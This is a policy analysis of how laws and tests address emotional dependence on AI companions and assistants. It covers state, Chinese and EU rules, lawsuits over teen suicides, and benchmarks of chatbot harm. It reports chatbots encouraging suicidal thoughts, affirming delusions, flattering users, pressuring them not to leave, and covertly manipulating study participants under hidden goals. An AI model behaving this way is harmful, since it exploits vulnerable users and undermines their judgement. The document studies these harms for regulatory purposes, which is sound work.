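For users under 18, operators will have to turn off push notifications and memory that carries over between conversations, and limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, although older teenagers may get memory under certain conditions. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from flattering a child excessively, expressing romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, discouraging breaks or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. These rules bear on both what a child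 believes and whether the child returns to the chatbot, and the limit on memory restricts how far the chatbot can build on what the child has disclosed.

Some cases will be hard to judge. If a lonely 15-year-old writes that the chatbot is the only one who listens, the chatbot can reply kindly and suggest talking to an aunt or a school counsellor. Adding "I'm always here for you" might count as encouraging reliance, though many adults would say the same to a child they cared about.

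The law also bars a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless the chatbot is an FDA-regulated medical device and subject to HIPAA. Like Vermont's exception for FDA-authorised software, this exception is currently of little use to generative chatbots.

Under California's new chatbot legislation, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, provided this would not put the child in serious danger, or give the child a quick way to contact a crisis line. This is more flexible than the account in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026), which reports that operators will have to alert parents. A teenager who is afraid of a parent may therefore still be able to get help without the parent being told.

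Operators must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and submit to independent audits. Those that do not determine users' ages must give everyone the children's protections. Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, apparently in January 2027. Most of the new duties begin six months later, so children could have less protection in the meantime.

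### Other American companion laws

New York's law, set out in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), is narrower. It applies to systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A system must do all three to be covered. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that California's definition requires neither memory of the user nor unprompted questions.

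The label also matters more in New York, because the law excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. OpenAI could point to its advertising for ChatGPT as evidence that the exclusion applies. A covered operator must detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. It must also tell users they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction (though not more than once a day) and every three hours during long ones. Mondaq's *State Companion Bot Laws* reports that the law took effect on 5 November 2025.

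*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that eleven states had chatbot laws by June 2026. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska had the broadest, which cover publicly available AI services that primarily simulate human conversation, whether or not they can sustain a relationship. These laws would apply more easily to an assistant without memory than California's would.

Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) explains that Washington's definition resembles California's. The Washington and Oregon laws take effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* reports that Washington requires hourly reminders for minors and a protocol for eating disorders as well as suicide. Oregon requires operators to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors.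 Washington also restricts "manipulative engagement techniques", and IAPP's *A view from DC* gives the example of telling a child that a purchase is necessary to keep the relationship going. This restriction protects only minors, so it would not have helped an adult in a similar position whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed, who ended up paying for more messages to win back an AI boyfriend.

### China's rules on emotional interaction

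China published its final rules on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation, shows that they apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating, and that offer the public continuing emotional interaction. The rules exempt customer service, work assistants and education only if they do not involve such interaction. A homework tutor that began offering pupils continuing emotional interaction could therefore lose its exemption.

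The rules limit what a company may do to adults more than the American ones do. A provider may not aim to replace social contact or induce dependence. It may not pander to users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer. It must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and stop promptly when they ask to leave. This last rule would apply to the companions in the study by De Freitas and colleagues that used emotional pressure when someone said goodbye. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives, and those under 14 need a parent's consent for other human-like services.

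Providers must assess the safety of a service before launching it, and again in cases such as when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. If a user shows clear signs of an immediate threat to their life, the provider must intervene and notify a guardian or emergency contact. This could save lives, but it could also deter people who confide in a chatbot because they fear what would happen if they told a professional.

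Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the rules need clearer definitions and that users' mental condition should be considered in deciding who needs special protection. The special protections now go to minors and older people, so a 40-year-old with a history of psychosis gets only the general ones.

### Europe's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if they seriously weaken a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead the person to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, if it meets the same harm condition.

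The Act's ban does not require a company to intend harm. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give the example of a wellbeing chatbot that leads vulnerable users into dangerous habits, such as exercising without rest. The ban could apply even if the provider only wanted to make people healthier. Calling a system a wellbeing tool does not exempt it, although the Act has a limited exception for lawful medical treatment.

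The requirement of significant harm excludes a lot of conduct that looks manipulative, such as the "one more thing" reply that kept people chatting for an extra minute or so. An AI companion that repeatedly threatened suicide to keep a depressed user from leaving would be a much stronger case. Regulators would still have to show that the threats changed what the user did, and that the resulting harm was significant or likely to be. Gradual dependence would be harder to prove because it may not involve any single decision.

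### Who can enforce these laws

| Law | What triggers it | Who enforces it | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Ability to meet social needs | Injured users | Their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| California, Adam's Law | The same, with child users | Public prosecutors, harmed children and their parents | Civil lawsuits |
| New York | Design that simulates a relationship | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day |
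| Oregon and Washington | Ability to act as a companion | Injured users, and in Washington also the attorney general | Civil lawsuits |
| China | Continuing emotional interaction | Cyberspace regulators and other agencies | Fines up to 200,000 yuan, or closure |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation with significant harm | National authorities, with some powers for the EU's AI Office | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

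Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts China's maximum fine at about $30,000. A large company would hardly notice that, so the power to close a service matters far more. New York's penalty could reach about $5.5 million over a year. Europe has the largest fines, but violations of its ban are the hardest to prove. In California, only people who have been injured can sue under SB 243, so a company that never wrote a crisis protocol might face no lawsuit until someone was harmed.

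### Lawsuits over deaths

Ordinary liability law does not depend on what a company calls its chatbot. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had become deeply attached to a Character.AI character, died by suicide. Garcia argued that the app was a defectively designed product, that the company had been negligent and had failed to warn families, and that it had deceived users by letting characters present themselves as real people, including a therapist.

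In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the case to continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Under product liability law, a court can judge whether a design was unreasonably dangerous without deciding whether the app was therapy, entertainment or a friend. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case along with several others, so a jury will not rule on Garcia's claims.

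Adam Raine's parents brought similar claims against OpenAI in August 2025 over ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. They allege that its memory, human-like manner and constant agreement made their son dependent on it, and that it encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, arguing that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits followed the same month, involving four people who died by suicide and three who said ChatGPT had caused them severe psychological harm. None of these cases had reached trial by early 2026.

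Causation will probably be the hardest issue. A person who dies by suicide was often already ill, and OpenAI can argue that the illness or some other event led to the death. But in California a plaintiff generally has to show only that a defect was a substantial factor in the harm, rather than the sole cause. A chatbot that made an existing illness worse could meet that test. The chat logs would help show what the chatbot wrote, though not what the person would have done without it.

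According to the law firm ZwillGen, plaintiffs in several lawsuits also allege that chatbots fostered dependency or put engagement ahead of safety. Courts are used to compensating families for a death, but someone who has lost two years of friendships to a companion app would find it much harder to put a dollar value on that loss or to find a lawyer.

### Consumer protection

State attorneys general can act without waiting for an injured person to sue. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026. The case relies on data privacy laws and laws against unfair or deceptive practices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. Neither kind of law requires the chatbot to be a medical product.

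In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies measure harm to children, make money from engagement, design characters and use what people tell the chatbots. They include makers of general assistants as well as a specialist companion company. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, though what it learns can lead to enforcement.

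The FTC can act against deceptive practices, such as a false promise of confidentiality, and unfair ones. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Suppose an app makes canceling difficult and keeps charging people after they try to leave. Together, their losses are a substantial injury that they could not easily avoid.

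Under the FTC's 1980 policy on unfairness, emotional harm does not ordinarily make a practice unfair. The agency therefore has much clearer grounds to act against a company that takes people's money or data than against one whose app makes people dependent or sad to leave. The policy was written long before products could hold a conversation, and the agency could change it.

### Scope, cost and free speech

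Critics of capability-based laws worry that they will cover harmless products. Almost any modern language model can console someone, so a broad definition could include a recipe assistant that remembers a user's divorce. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states during the 2026 sessions. Their definitions vary, so a small company might need legal advice to find out which bills apply to it.

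Broad coverage is easy to defend when the duty is light. Someone who is suicidal may turn to a recipe assistant that can discuss a divorce, and giving that person a crisis number takes little effort. Broad coverage is harder to defend for annual audits, which could cost a small charity more than its chatbot does. A law can reduce this problem by covering many products but imposing the expensive duties only on those with many users or evident risks.

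High compliance costs could also lead companies to withdraw services people value. Slingshot withdrew Ash from the UK because it was unsure how medical-device law applied, and some Ash users moved to ChatGPT. A function-based rule would place similar duties on both products, so people who lost one would be less likely to switch to a more lightly regulated one. But OpenAI can pay for auditors more easily than a start-up can, so its support for Adam's Law, which Lecher reports, is weak evidence that the law will be cheap for everyone.

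In October 2025 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have kept chatbots from minors unless companies could ensure that the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations. Newsday (2025) quotes his concern that the bill "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" for minors. His concern was justified, because no company could meet that requirement. Language models generate replies partly at random, and even the best ones sometimes fail in tests. Adam's Law instead requires "reasonable measures", which companies can take, though courts will have to decide what counts as reasonable.

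In the United States, the First Amendment may block some of these duties. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because it restricted their access to protected speech. Courts are usually more willing to accept rules requiring companies to give customers plain facts, so a required notice that a chatbot is AI would probably survive a challenge. Limits on notifications or session length regulate how a product works, but they also restrict access to conversation. A ban on excessive flattery is more vulnerable because it targets what the chatbot says.

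Judge Conway wrote that she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that Character.AI's output was speech. But she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech, so the question is far from settled. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* describes a December 2025 presidential order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, partly on First Amendment grounds. The order does not cancel any state law, and its proposal for federal legislation would exempt child-safety rules.

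China's rules show why free-speech protections are worth some inconvenience. The article that bans pandering to users until they become dependent also bans content that goes against "socialist core values". A government that can decide which influences on users are unhealthy can include political ones. American legislators can reduce this risk by regulating memory, notifications and how users leave before they regulate what a chatbot says, because rules on those features affect every opinion equally.

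### Whether reminders change anything

Nearly all these laws rely on notices, and the evidence that notices work is poor. The notice tested in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* had little effect on people's warmth towards the chatbot. A reminder can correct someone who mistakes a chatbot for a person, but Weizenbaum's secretary and most of the people Cao and colleagues interviewed already knew they were confiding in a machine.

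Notices are more useful where people are misled. In the UK trial, a notice would have informed the pupils who thought a human was teaching them. SB 243 sensibly requires its general notice only in such cases, whereas New York requires one for everyone.

Repeating a notice could even be harmful. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026 that reminding isolated people that their companion is not human may deepen their distress. This is plausible for someone who turned to a chatbot because they had nobody else, but it remains a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by randomly varying how often people get reminders over several weeks and measuring both how lonely they are and how much they use the chatbot.

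A reminder to take a break has a different purpose. It interrupts the user without having to change any beliefs, but people can easily ignore it. Internal TikTok documents reported by NPR in 2024 showed that a default prompt after an hour, which teenagers could get past by entering a passcode, reduced their average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

Adam's Law goes further by ending a child's session after an hour unless a parent has changed the limit. That should reduce use of a particular chatbot much more than a message would. But the two-hour daily limit applies separately to each operator, so a teenager who uses up their time on Character.AI can switch to ChatGPT.

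## Testing for influence and dependence, and the duties that could follow

If a rule applies to a chatbot because of how it can affect people, someone has to measure those effects. Researchers can simulate users, experiment on volunteers, or study existing conversations. No single method shows both what effects a chatbot can have and how often it has them.

### Simulated patients

Many safety tests for mental health use three language models. One plays a troubled user, one is the chatbot under test, and one scores the conversation. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind called SIM-VAIL, which looks for replies that would help most people but harm some. For example, reassuring someone that they locked the door is usually harmless but can feed the worries of a person with obsessive-compulsive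 disorder.

The researchers gave each simulated user one of five vulnerabilities, such as mania, and one of six aims, such as getting approval for a risky plan. They ran each combination three times on each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns. The simulated users deliberately tried to provoke harmful replies, so the results don't measure how often chatbots fail in ordinary use. Users with psychosis or mania drew the most concerning replies, and replies tended to become more concerning as conversations went on.

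Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, averaging 1.02 on a scale from 1 (no concern) to 10. GPT-5 came next with 3.02, and Grok 4 did worst. Because Anthropic's own models had played the users and scored the replies, the researchers tested Sonnet again with GPT-5 in both roles. Sonnet's score rose to 1.9, still better than any other chatbot's in the first test. But if a law had set the limit at 1.5, whether Sonnet passed would have depended on which company's models ran the test.

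Human examiners don't agree closely either. When 27 clinicians rated exchanges from the test, their ratings correlated at 0.41 with each other and 0.49 with the AI judge's. Microsoft AI funded this check and employs one of the lead researchers. Its chatbot, Copilot, was not among the nine chatbots tested.

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) got closer agreement by asking narrower questions. Its test covers only suicide risk. It recommends that 100 simulated users each have two conversations of up to 30 turns with the chatbot. An AI judge then answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, such as whether the chatbot followed up a hint of suicidal thoughts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, clinicians agreed with each other at 0.77, and the AI judge agreed with them at least as well. Some disagreements were still serious. *How do we understand when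 AI chatbots fail*, a critique of these tests by the therapist epachesky, notes that one clinician could see "high potential for harm" where another saw "best practice".

VERA-MH could help a regulator check whether a chatbot handles a crisis properly, because it tests for specific actions. It can't detect dependence, since every conversation starts without memory of the last. It also covers only the model's text, so it misses pop-up warnings and any staff who might step in.

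*MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 12 models perform as therapists. All averaged below 4 out of 6, and they did worse in longer conversations and with more severely ill patients. Such a score is more useful for judging a product sold as therapy than for judging whether a general assistant is safe, because a kind and sensible friend might also score badly as a therapist.

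Simulations let researchers replay a conversation with one thing changed. When Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced the first clearly concerning reply with a safer one, the chatbot's next five replies were about 0.4 points less concerning on average. Simulations can also cover longer periods of use. *SimAI* (2026) simulated prolonged conversations with 42 vulnerable users, but its researchers stress that the results describe how the models behave, not what happens to real patients. For example, these simulations can't show whether a real user would lose touch with friends.

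### Experiments with people

People who read a conversation may react differently from people who take part in one. *COMPANIONSIM* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) used Google's Gemini to generate 2,240 conversations, most of which featured a companion-like behaviour such as claiming to have feelings. Over 4,000 people in four countries read some of them, and they liked and trusted the companion-like chatbots less than the others. Yet in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who talked to friendlier chatbots found them more likeable and engaging. The studies tested different behaviours, which may explain some of the contrast. But readers don't receive any comfort themselves, so a company that relied on their ratings could badly underestimate how attached its users would become.

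*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. In one group, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In a second, it had a hidden goal but instructions not to deceive. A third group read cards that favoured one side.

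In the policy experiments, the version told to manipulate used a manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies, and the other version did so in 8.8%. Both changed opinions more than the cards did, with no detectable difference between the two versions. In the supplement experiments, only the version told to manipulate reversed more people's preferences than the cards did. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures. A regulator therefore can't estimate a chatbot's influence just by counting its manipulative sentences, or assume that a test in one country applies in another.

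Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation wrongs people by undermining their reasoning, even if it fails to change their minds. That is a reason to count manipulative tactics even when they don't work. A ban on specific tactics would also be easier to enforce than a ban on harmful influence, because the evidence would be in the chat log.

The funds and supplements in these experiments were fictitious because deliberately harming participants would be unethical. One short conversation also cannot show whether someone is becoming dependent. That takes trials of at least several weeks, and a company would have to run new trials when it changed its chatbot substantially.

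### Finding dependence in real conversations

Companies could instead look for signs of dependence in their users' conversations. *From Reliance to Overreliance* analysed 114 Character.AI and Replika conversations donated by 110 adults. The researchers looked for 14 behaviours linked to overreliance, such as letting the chatbot decide whether an emotional reaction was justified. They found at least one of these behaviours in 63.2% of the conversations, but harm connected with the chatbot in only 10.5%. An alarm triggered by a single sign would therefore flag about six times as many conversations as showed harm. The researchers recommend acting on repeated patterns instead, and responding more strongly as the signs build up.

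They also tested whether AI could find these behaviours automatically. It did well on 12 of the 14, but one message in five in the test showed the behaviour in question, far more than in real use. Users deferred to the chatbot's judgement in only 87 of 12,726 messages, or about 0.7%. Suppose a detector catches 90% of such messages and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. In the test, 92% of its flags would be correct. In real use the share would be:

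0.9 × 0.007 / (0.9 × 0.007 + 0.02 × 0.993) ≈ 0.24

Three out of four flags would be wrong. Requiring several flags over a month would reduce these errors, unless the detector kept making the same mistake about the same person.

No detector caught the other two behaviours, returning compulsively and no longer needing to talk to other people. These come closest to dependence, but the researchers had found only one example of the first and five of the second. A company could look for compulsive use in login times, but it would probably have to ask users whether they still see their friends.

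Companies can analyse far more conversations than outside researchers can. In *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used AI to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for conversations that could weaken a person's judgement, such as those where Claude confirmed a suspicion about a partner without question or wrote an emotional message that the user sent unchanged. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality. The equivalent rates were about one in 2,100 for distorting value judgements and one in 6,000 for leading users to act against their own values.

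At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 77,000 of the first kind. Users also gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to others, so a company can't rely on user ratings to reveal the problem. But the study measured potential harm, and the researchers could not follow what happened to users afterwards. Anthis and colleagues note that outside researchers usually can't use companies' systems for analysing conversations. European law already gives approved researchers access to some data from the largest online platforms, and lawmakers could extend this to chatbots, with strict privacy rules.

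### What developers have committed to

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model would reach it if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm by doing so. Before releasing such a model publicly, Google DeepMind would have to make a documented case that its safeguards were adequate. The company calls the threshold exploratory and does not quantify it. The framework also sets a lower warning level for biological and other weapons, but not for manipulation.

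The threshold concerns misuse, where someone uses a model to harm others. It might not apply if Google's own chatbot made millions of people dependent without anyone intending it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a manipulation assessment with a section on outside testing. Even so, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by frontierrisk, criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability.

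OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework set a threshold for persuasion, which it tracked alongside dangers such as cyberattacks. In 2024 the company rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion, judging it roughly as persuasive as ordinary human writing. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework and said it would deal with the risk in other ways, such as banning the use of its products for political campaigning.

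In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. It did not name a score on these tests that would stop a model's release.

Versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy up to 2025 set thresholds for weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research, but not for manipulation. The company addresses manipulation and reliance mainly in its guidance for Claude's behavior, published in January 2026. The guidance rules out manipulation, allows Claude to offer emotional support while caring whether the person has other sources of it, and accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. The guidance sets an aim for training but no limit that an outsider could check.

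All three companies have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which requires more of them. Makers of the most powerful models agree to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, so OpenAI has committed to assessing a danger that it removed from its own framework. But the code mainly covers strategic attempts to influence large populations or important decision-makers. A chatbot that unintentionally convinced thousands of lonely people that their families didn't care about them wouldn't fit that description well. The code also lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable.

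### Proposed duties

Some proposals would place duties on chatbot operators. In *Nature* in 2025, the neuroscientist Ziv Ben-Zion proposed requiring emotionally responsive AI to recognise severe distress and suggest help. Laws on AI companions already require something similar, but the duty could extend to any system to which people can disclose such distress. *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (Cooper, Guridi and colleagues, 2026) notes that ChatGPT already directs suicidal users to hotlines, and describes criticism that a phone number is not enough. The criticism is reasonable, and VERA-MH suggests a better minimum, in which the chatbot asks about the danger and guides the person towards human help.

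A second duty would be to let people leave. China's rules already require companions to stop promptly when asked. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) are concerned with ending the whole relationship, because a relationship with an AI has no natural end. They quote a Replika user who worried about what would happen to the chatbot without him. They suggest a possible model for a kinder ending in Tamagotchis, virtual pets of the 1990s, some of which grew up, found a partner and left. A companion could similarly wish its user well, though a regulator would find it easier to ban pleas and threats than to require a kind ending.

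The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued since the 2010s that companies people trust with sensitive information should owe them duties of confidentiality and loyalty, as doctors and lawyers do. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed the idea of loyalty further in 2021, arguing that companies should not use people's data or design products in ways that conflict with those people's best interests. For example, a company would be disloyal if its assistant used a user's sadness about their sister to sell them a subscription.

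Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company can't be loyal to its users if its profits depend on exploiting their data and attention. This objection is strong against a vague duty of loyalty, which courts would struggle to apply and companies could claim to meet, but weaker against specific bans, such as a ban on using what people confide for advertising. Lawmakers could also ban training an AI companion to maximise the time people spend with it. Knox and colleagues cite XiaoIce, a popular Chinese companion whose makers explicitly optimised it for engagement.

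The EU code already requires signatories to report when a powerful model contributes to a death or to serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. They must report a death within 10 days of learning of the model's involvement, and serious harm within 15 days. Extending this duty to companion apps would help regulators notice rare harms that trials are too small to detect. The cause would often be uncertain in early reports, so regulators should use them to decide what to investigate, not to count how many people chatbots had harmed.

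Companies could also be required to warn people before changing or closing a companion. *From Reliance to Overreliance* cites research on the closure of the app Soulmate, which some users experienced as the loss of a relationship, with grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. Knox and colleagues include the risk that a companion will be discontinued in their list of companions' harmful traits. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning in August 2025, complaints led it to restore the model for paying users within days. It gave about two weeks' notice before removing it again in February 2026. Notice gives people time to save conversations and arrange other support, but a bankrupt start-up may be unable to keep its service running through a notice period.

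Clinical evidence is the most expensive requirement, so deciding which chatbots need it matters most. Cooper and colleagues interviewed 24 experts and concluded that the duties owed to a tool's users depend on the benefit they are guaranteed. If a chatbot's makers promise that it will relieve particular symptoms, it resembles an over-the-counter drug and needs proof that it works. If they promise only general wellbeing, it is more like a nutritional supplement. Some experts thought it was responsible to offer a supplement-like chatbot if it posed little risk, while others disagreed. The comparison helps determine when to require proof of benefit, but a chatbot can still harm someone even if its makers promise very little.

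### Ability, use or purpose

The main difficulty with rules based on ability is that a persuasive model does no harm to people it never tries to persuade. A company might use the same model to write software and to run a companion app. Even in the experiment on covert persuasion, where the assistant had instructions to influence people, it seldom found an opening. The average effect depends on both:

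average effect = share of people it tries to influence × average effect on each of them

An ability test measures how far a model can shift opinions, but not how often it does. If a model could shift opinions by 0.3 standard deviations but did so with only one user in 100, the average shift across its users would be 0.003. That influence would still matter to the people affected, but it would be a poor reason to impose the same burdens on every capable model.

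A company can measure a model's ability to persuade before anyone gets hurt, and it can start using that ability by changing a single line in the system prompt. It therefore makes sense for the ability itself to trigger low-effort precautions and a duty to test for influence.

Observed use is better evidence of harm, but it comes only after people have used the product, and a company can avoid finding harm by not looking for it. Large services should therefore have to look. This conflicts with privacy, because a company has to analyse what people tell it in confidence to notice that someone is in trouble. *From Reliance to Overreliance* used detectors that ran on the researchers' own computers to avoid sending the conversations to another company. A chatbot company could do the same, keep the results separate from advertising, and give regulators totals instead of transcripts.

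Stated purpose says little about harm, but it fits proof of benefit. A company that claims to treat depression has made a claim that a trial can test. The triggers could therefore be divided like this:

| Duty | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Respond to a crisis and let users leave | Ability to hold an open-ended conversation |
| Protect confidences and don't exploit them | Ability to receive or store them |
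| Run trials of influence and dependence | That ability, plus a large number of users |
| Respond to signs of dependence | A repeated pattern in someone's use |
| Give notice before a change or closure | Evidence that many people use the product as a companion |
| Report serious harm | Evidence that the product may have contributed |
| Provide clinical evidence | A claim to treat an illness |

### One assistant with memory

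Suppose a company launches a general assistant that remembers earlier conversations. The company advertises it as help with work and never mentions mental health. One user asks it for spreadsheet formulas. Another tells it that their sister forgot their birthday, and is soon talking to it every night.

From the first day, the assistant must respond properly if either user mentions suicide, and must end the conversation when a user says goodbye. The company must not sell what the second user has revealed about the sister or use it to target advertising. The person with the spreadsheet would hardly notice these rules. Once the company has millions of users, it should test whether the assistant's memory and manner make people more dependent, though it doesn't need to run a depression trial. It could, for example, give randomly chosen groups different versions for several months.

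After four months, the company's software detects that the second user often logs in during the night and lets the assistant decide whether to answer the sister's messages. This might be dependence, or the user might have a new baby and a difficult sister. The assistant could first mention the pattern and ask whether the conversations are still helping. If the user writes that they have stopped seeing friends, the assistant could suggest ways to get back in touch with them, and it could stop sending notifications that invite the user to return. It shouldn't lock an adult out based on a detector that is often wrong.

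If the company decides to replace the model, it will see from its records that thousands of people use the assistant as this person does, so it should warn them and let them save their conversations. If the user had instead come to believe that the sister was poisoning them, and the assistant had agreed for weeks before the user went to hospital, the company should report the case once it learned of it, even though the illness might have begun without the assistant.

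The same software might flag a woman who talks to an AI companion every evening but still sees her friends. If the assistant raises the concern and she replies that the conversations are helping and that she is on her way out to dinner, it should drop the subject.
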